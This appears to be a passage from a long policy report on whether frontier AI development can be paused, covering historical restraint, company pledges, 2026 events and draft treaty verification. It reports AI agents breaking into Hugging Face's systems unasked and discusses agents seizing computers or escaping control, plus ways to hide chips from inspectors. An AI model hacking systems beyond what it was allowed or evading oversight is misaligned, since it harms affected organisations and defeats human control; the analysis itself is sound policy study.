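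Editing human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit has met stronger resistance. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that starting a pregnancy with edited embryos would be irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to alter to protect them from HIV, and a third child followed. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

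Grace cites human genetic modification as a technology that countries have held back from without an explicit agreement, even though using it might make them more competitive. As with cloning, though, that gain would take decades to appear, and parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. He Jiankui also needed only a small team and some embryos to create gene-edited babies. The norm against doing so didn't stop him, though it probably discouraged others from copying him.

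The most recent case is mirror life. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and urged researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

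They didn't ask anyone to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make those without a living mirror cell. Nobody is known to have ignored the appeal in the two years since, but mirror life is still far off, so researchers have given up very little by holding back.

### The cases compared

| | Expected gain | Who could do it | Detection | Substitutes | Visible harm before action | How long restraint lasted | Result |
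|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Great military power | A few dozen states | Tests easy, secret plants harder | Protection by an ally | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Since 1968 for most states | Slowed the spread |
| **Biological weapons** | Doubtful military value | Many states | Hard | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Some | Since 1972, with large-scale Soviet cheating | Stopped open programmes |
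| **CFCs** | Moderate profits | Chemical companies in many countries | Good, from air samples | Yes | Yes, ozone loss | Since 1987 | Stopped nearly all production and redirected industry |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Large but distant | A small number of laboratories | Hard | Few | No | 7 months | Slowed briefly, then redirected |
| **Embryo editing** | Health benefits, perhaps enhancement | Many laboratories | Hard until birth | Embryo screening | No | Since 2015, with one known breach | Slowed greatly |
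| **Mirror bacteria** | Small so far | Nobody yet | Hard | Mirror molecules made by chemists | No | 2 years so far | Redirected so far |
| **Poison gas, 1899** | A possible way out of deadlock | Several industrial states | Easy once used | None that broke the deadlock | Little | 16 years | Failed |
| **Frontier AI** | Very large in business, science and war | A handful of companies, with others months behind | Large data centres easy, their use harder | Existing or narrower AI for some uses | Some, but no catastrophe | No general halt | Undecided |

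Seven historical cases are too few to prove which column matters most, but the column on substitutes separates the successes from the failures fairly well. In most of the successes, people could get much of what they wanted in another way. Detecting cheating seems to matter more when there is a lot to gain from it, and less when there is little, as with mirror bacteria. Visible harm helped produce the Montreal Protocol, but scientists acted without it at Asilomar and over mirror life, while their communities were small and the work was at an early stage. AI is long past that stage, and many thousands of people have built careers on it.

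Whether AI has a substitute depends on what people are asked to give up. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book that argues for halting superintelligence, suggests that people could keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars and give up only the research toward more powerful AI. Most states have similarly renounced nuclear bombs but may still run nuclear power stations. A company would still have to forgo its next model and much of its expected income. A country without frontier AI of its own might rely on an ally's, as West Germany relied on American missiles, but this wouldn't help the two leading countries.

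### How far the comparison with AI holds

On an optimistic reading, societies turn down valuable technologies quite often, sometimes for bad reasons. Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. *Muddling Along*, by AI Impacts, recounts that in 1973 the United States Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about a fifth. The country started hardly any new plants for decades, yet its economy kept growing and it did not need a police state to enforce the rules. Most of the global pauses AI Impacts has found lasted about fifty years.

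This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can resist a profitable technology. A fifty-year delay in AI would also be extremely valuable. But nuclear power had ready substitutes, and the United States was in no danger from France continuing to build reactors. American officials would worry far more if the United States halted AI development and China continued.

On the pessimistic reading, none of these technologies combined AI's economic value, range of uses and military importance. Nuclear weapons were militarily important but had little commercial use. CFCs were profitable but had little effect on the balance of power between states. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring a country little more security once it can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. Private companies are developing AI, while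 governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

Maas accepts much of this. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed long investment before it earned any money, or when one institution controlled the whole project. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each model along the way. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement.

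The combination is new, which should lower confidence that a halt would succeed. It doesn't show that a halt is impossible, because nuclear weapons were also unprecedented, and experts who predicted their spread from the history of earlier weapons were badly wrong. The usefulness of AI also gives governments more to bargain with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounced the bomb, and a treaty on superintelligence could offer access to safer systems. But dangerous AI work is hard to tell apart from safer work. A reactor is hard to mistake for anything else, while AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

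### The cases that go missing

Both collections probably miss many examples of restraint. A proposal that a committee turned down may survive only in an archive, if at all, so it is harder to find than a weapon that was built and used. Maas adds that people tend to explain restraint away. When a government rejects a weapon because of the danger, later writers may assume that it would never have worked. Experts' shared assumptions can reinforce this tendency. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American nuclear experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of history that shaped how they saw both the nuclear past and its future.

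There is an equally strong bias the other way, because people looking for examples of restraint will collect cases that only resemble it. Some abandoned technologies were just bad ideas. Excalibur, a planned X-ray laser for shooting down missiles, appears in both collections, though its designers never got it to work as a weapon. An old project that ran out of money can look like a moral decision if somebody also objected to it. Neither collection starts from a full list of dangerous technologies that people wanted, so nobody can calculate how often restraint succeeds. If 40 of Maas's 160 candidates were genuine, the success rate would be 40% if there were 100 such technologies in total, but only 4% if there were 1,000.

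Secrecy also distorts the record. In 1978, before the accident at Sverdlovsk, an outsider could easily have counted the ban on biological weapons as a complete success, although the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for years. Many of the current successes may also not last. Geoengineering will become more tempting as the planet warms, and American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to study embryo editing.

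## What has come of attempts to slow AI so far?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the important developers, and a government moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training its Gemini model, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

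In April 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The leading developer was already doing part of what the letter asked, for its own reasons. By December, Google had announced a version of Gemini that it said beat GPT-4 on most tests. This was an unplanned test and far from a clean one, since OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 in the meantime, but it supports the view that one company holding back won't stop the others. Nobody tried the pause the letter proposed, in which all the developers would hold back together.

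The letter may have had more effect on politics. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump cancelled that order when he took office in January 2025. He also told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. His administration's AI plan, published that July, said the United States was in a race for "global dominance".

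### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

In September 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI adopted a similar policy that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme to link such promises. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all study the danger, add precautions and then resume. Alaga and Schuett described four versions: a voluntary one that relied on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement.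 Only the voluntary version resembles what happened, and even then no company promised to stop because a rival's model had failed a test.

When models did approach a threshold, the companies added safeguards and carried on. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give real help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters, as its policy required. The promise to pause would have applied only if the safeguards had not been ready.

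The companies also weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

This is good evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises. But both companies cited their rivals' conduct as the reason, and a rule that also bound those rivals would have removed that reason. The history therefore supports the first step of the futility argument, that no single actor can stop AI by abstaining, much better than the second, that no feasible coalition can stop everyone.

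### The summer of 2026

Anthropic reported that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. In June the company called for an option to slow or pause AI development. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also called for binding tests and the power to block the release of models that failed them. He compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

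In July, without being asked to, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

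The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and calls it the most important open letter in years. On 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September there were nearly 1,400 signatures.

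These employees asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, which made the statement easy to sign. Still, it counts against Matthew Barnett's claim that companies press ahead simply because they judge the risk worth taking. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," which is the first step of the futility argument, but he concluded that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

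In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. In early September it delayed the launch to strengthen the safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

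### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, writing that two things had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed him because he thought a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

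Amodei set out three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
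2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei described four levels of agreement, from narrow bans to a full pause.

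The first step doesn't slow AI development by itself. An evaluator who sits in on meetings and reads internal records can report that a company has broken a promise, but only if the company has made one. The slowing would begin with the second step, which depends mainly on the permitted rate of progress, and the essay left that rate for others to settle.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) saw this as the first problem to solve. Companies could define pacing by what their models can do, by how they allocate compute, or by how they divide resources between serving current models and developing new ones. The last might be the easiest to check from company accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on compute and infrastructure for research and future models as on serving customers. A rule that capped research at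 half of the total would therefore have forced a large and visible change. It would also have favoured companies with many customers, since they could spend more on research under the same rule.

On the day the essay appeared, Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk, who supplies Anthropic with data-centre capacity, wrote, "Dario is right." Both reactions appear in Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman also told his employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down. The heads of three rival American companies had thus publicly agreed that the field was moving too fast.

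### Who objected

Some critics thought Amodei was protecting his company. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay argued for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, also objected that power would become concentrated. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

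A slowdown that froze everyone in place would indeed help the leading company, especially if the rules were expensive to follow and applied to small competitors too. But this is an objection to letting the leader design the rules, not to regulation, which Karpf himself wants. One way to judge the leader's sincerity is to look at how much its proposals would hurt it. Outside evaluators and a delay to its own next model would place some burden on Anthropic. A ban on selling advanced chips to China, which its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for the same day, would hurt its Chinese competitors much more.

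Within days, Chinese officials rejected the idea of a slowdown, and the foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". Scott Singer attributed the reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to American attempts to contain its economy, and thought China's position might change once its companies saw more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Heck's request can't have helped, because when a company asks a country to slow down with it and also asks its own government to cut off that country's chips, the proposed slowdown looks like part of the effort to cut off chips. Amodei defends the combination, and in November he still wanted cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

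Trump wasn't interested in pacing either. Anton Leicht thought the president could obstruct it even if most of the industry agreed, because a single major developer refusing to join would leave almost as much risk as before. He also thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

Antitrust law was another obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because cartels do this to raise prices, and an agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to release better models more slowly could look much the same. Some people think Trump could use these laws to stop the companies from coordinating. But each company can still slow down on its own, all of them can lobby together for regulation, and Congress can order them all to slow down or exempt them from the ban. So the law mostly blocks agreements to slow down that companies make without the government,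 and Amodei conceded as much when he wrote that his second step would need government support.

### What governments agreed to

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round of talks planned for November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. During the visit, China also promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, but neither government made a comparable promise about AI.

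An incident channel is still worth having. If an AI system that had escaped its developer's control began attacking Chinese networks from American computers, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis. But they went on building missiles, and the AI agreement likewise doesn't limit what either country may build.

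On 29 September, four days after Xi left, Trump gathered the heads of the technology companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump was using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and he signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term too.

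The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including internal monitoring, outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to think the accord was enough, and wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

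The accord extended Amodei's first step, at least formally, to companies that hadn't volunteered for it. That was a change for an administration that had begun by cancelling AI rules. But the signatories didn't agree to slow down, and Trump vowed that day not to "stifle" AI. OpenAI presented new products the same day, including a personal assistant, and was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. Altman did say the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

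All this is weaker evidence for the inevitability claim than it looks, because American and Chinese officials declined to limit frontier AI, rather than trying and finding that they couldn't enforce the limits. Their refusal is a serious obstacle, and anyone campaigning for a halt will probably meet it again. But it can end when the people in charge change their minds or lose office. The events of 2026 have barely tested whether governments could verify and enforce a halt if they wanted one.

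### Did anything slow down?

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay. He proposed an American law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access. It would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law.

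Amodei also said Anthropic had acted without waiting for a law. Embedded evaluators had started work, he said, and the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

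Together with OpenAI's delay, that makes three cases in which a leading company said it had held something back, or would do so:

| | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August and September** | Development and then launch of Astra | Probably no more than about two months, since people were using Astra by October |
| **Anthropic, by November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
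| **Anthropic, from November** | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model |

Anthropic's six-week delay is the most interesting of these because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be a very substantial commercial sacrifice, and it shows that a company can hold back a little without being ruined, even just after selling shares to the public.

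The six-week delay slows AI only slightly. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures, the compute used to train a frontier model increases by about a fifth in six weeks. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic would need nearly nine such delays to gain one year, and its competitors would have to match them. While pretraining is delayed, researchers can still use the same chips for experiments or improve existing models.

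The 14-day wait is shorter but may matter more later. If a company needs six months to produce each new generation of models, waiting two weeks before using the latest one makes the cycle about 8% longer. If AI researchers shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would make it nearly 50% longer. A fixed wait therefore slows development only a little now, but would slow it more during the runaway improvement that Amodei fears. However, Anthropic describes the wait as experimental, and people can keep using the previous model for research in the meantime.

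The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such gestures achieve much. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and its competitors copy them. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is then encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. If the best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate", as he thinks, the gain in safety does not justify the added speed. The record so far partly supports both men. OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators after Anthropic had done so, but neither company's restraint has visibly slowed its rivals.

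Neither spending nor releases show signs of a slowdown. In November Anthropic still had roughly $900 billion of commitments, mostly for compute, and it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. By the end of that month OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2. But spending and releases would be slow to reflect a slowdown, because companies sign for data centres years ahead and much of the work on a model released in November would have been done before Amodei's September essay. If the leading companies had begun to slow down that autumn, most of the effect would appear in 2027.

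Release dates may also become less informative. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

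A company that kept its best models to itself would seem from outside to have slowed down, but it could still use those models to build better ones. The employees who signed in July wanted to be able to slow that process. Withholding the models would still protect the public from some kinds of misuse, and competitors could no longer learn from the models' answers.

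## Could an international halt be checked and enforced?

Countries, like companies, can keep developing AI in secret. Before the United States or China agreed to stop developing frontier AI, each would want to know what was happening in the other's data centres. Amodei thinks nobody has a real way to enforce such an agreement. A few groups have tried to design enforcement measures, down to how many chips a person could keep in a garage.

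Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI but stop developers from making it more capable, perhaps for decades. They describe the numbers in the draft as their best guesses.

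### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and treats runs differently by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and data. It may use only techniques on an approved list.
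- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, the model underlying R1, so the ban would have covered it. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public, so the draft separately limits improvements to old models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

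Owners would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it to a site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. It allows research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

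The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that can act only when both agree. Taiwan, home of the chip maker TSMC, is a diplomatic problem because China claims it. But international nuclear inspectors already visit Taiwan, even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start with sales records, since so few companies make AI chips, and compare them with what owners declare. They could then look for buildings that use suspicious amounts of electricity. How well this works depends on the size of the cluster. The table uses the draft's figures for computing speed and its deadlines for finding clusters, and counts 700 watts for each chip:

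| H100 chips in the cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | 2 years |

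Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably find those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred chips draw about as much power as a fast charger for electric cars, which is too little for satellites to detect.

This makes the draft's main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, much harder to check than a looser one. A cheat could pass it in four months with a hundred hidden chips, but would need several thousand to reach 10²⁶, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2025, within a year. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because nobody knows where the danger begins, and to allow for better algorithms. The low limit gives a margin of safety, so a few violations wouldn't be catastrophic, but inspectors couldn't rule them out.

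Local police can trace most small owners through sales records, tips and offers to buy their chips. A foreign government worries instead that the local police are helping owners hide their chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 100,000 of those were in one place, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks, but they would also be hard to hide.

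### Telling training from ordinary use

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a small group of chips can answer questions by itself. So inspectors could split the chips into small groups and connect the groups with cables too slow for training. They could also install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. These methods use existing equipment, though nobody has tried them between rival countries on this scale.

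A more exact method is to make operators log what each chip does and have inspectors rerun a random sample of the work. If 1% of the logged work is really forbidden training and inspectors rerun 300 randomly chosen pieces, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one forbidden piece. The operator must commit to the log before learning which pieces the inspectors will choose. Identical work can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless variation from a false log. The method doesn't cover chips that aren't in the log.

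Ideally, chips would have built-in mechanisms that report how they are used. Today's chips have some security features that could help, but a capable government could probably defeat them. Scher and colleagues think chips able to resist such a government are two to five years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for a somewhat easier goal, equipment to monitor data centres that inspectors can already enter. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. A halt that began tomorrow might therefore shut down much of today's AI and be far less popular than the draft's promise of continued access suggests.

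Training has also become harder to tell apart from use since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. Developers now do much of their later training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes. While the model makes those attempts, the chips do the same work as when they serve customers. More importantly, Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 weren't capable enough to speed up AI research much just by running. They warned that a treaty would need more invasive controls once models could. According to Amodei, models could do this by September 2026.

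An unregistered cluster can already run a large model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 at one byte per parameter. One copy on sixteen chips won't overtake a frontier company, but a treaty that started now would have to cover how people use AI as well as how they train it. Monitoring use is the least developed part of verification.

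### Inspectors and informants

The draft lets any member ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year. However, the Executive Council has to approve every inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Without a similar rule in an AI treaty, the two countries that matter most would have to rely on their intelligence agencies to monitor each other.

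They would also rely on informants. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a verification method, because employees can credibly attest to their employers' claims. The draft treaty offers informants and their families asylum. A secret project big enough to matter would need engineers, technicians and builders, and any of them might be frightened enough by what they were making to report it. But the first senior defector from Biopreparat, the huge Soviet germ-weapons organisation, reached the West only in 1989, some fifteen years after it began.

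### Punishing a violator

Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. The draft allows any member, as a last resort, to sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, if the attack is necessary and proportionate. The other members promise not to retaliate. A country that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and members can still attack it afterwards if it resumes dangerous work.

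These threats are credible against a small country acting alone, and the United States and China could also apply a lot of economic pressure before using force. The threats are much less credible between the United States and China themselves, because both have nuclear weapons and no treaty clause can ensure that a nuclear power will treat an air strike on its soil as legitimate. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is hard to prevent, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. A halt between the two leading countries would last mainly because both still preferred it to a race.

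In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on the threat of attack rather than a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They think such projects are so easy to sabotage that this kind of deterrence already more or less exists between the superpowers.

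The advantage of relying on sabotage is that rivals don't have to trust or even talk to each other. But they do need to know when a project has become too dangerous, and without inspectors they would be guessing. Acting too late would let the project succeed, while acting too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, adds that countries may learn to defend their projects against sabotage. He calls the arrangement "dangerously unstable", though it might have a role as a backstop to an agreement.

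### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a third route in July 2026. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this plan, called Plan A, but doesn't predict that anyone will follow it.

Plan A begins like the draft treaty, with joint control over new chips and a search for existing ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan, the group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips would go to data centres that both countries can audit. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimated that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. It might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

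After that, the two plans differ. Plan A sets a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and both countries raise it together. Companies keep competing below the ceiling but must publish all their AI research. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops at systems about as good as the best human experts, and those systems work on alignment under heavy guard.

The plan also includes safeguards in case the deal collapses. Each country would hold a switch that could disable the other's chips, or each would build its data centres where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. In the interview's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. It is hard to imagine either military agreeing to this, but it addresses the weakest part of the draft treaty, since a country would gain much less by withdrawing if that meant losing its chips.

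*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an otherwise admiring reply, argues that the weak point is human behavior. Monitoring equipment can show both governments the same evidence, but officials still have to decide what it means. A total halt requires fewer of these judgements than a limit that rises every year, because inspectors only have to determine whether a large training run took place.

### Better algorithms and hidden projects

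Any limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years developers would need only 10²² FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁴ at the start. Sixteen unregistered chips can do that much computation in a week. After a little over eight years, 10²² FLOP would be enough to match a model that originally took 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

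This is why they want to restrict research, which they say is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Governments can probably enforce such a ban at home, where most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Washington would find it much harder to be sure that a few dozen people in a Chinese laboratory aren't improving algorithms with their government's approval, and Beijing would have the same difficulty with American laboratories.

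Carlsmith calculates that if the leader stopped advancing and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. By the same calculation, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips, the share that Plan A's inspectors might miss, would take about four years to match the most advanced AI it had when the halt began.

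The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is harder than catching up with old models. A small secret team would also improve algorithms more slowly than the whole industry does now. If it made only a third of the usual progress, the four years would become about twelve. But Plan A makes all research public, so the secret team could read everyone else's, and the plan therefore depends partly on the open projects staying ahead. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. A decade seems optimistic for a total halt, though less so for a deal that lets the open projects continue.

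Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He doubts that a halt could last for decades.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

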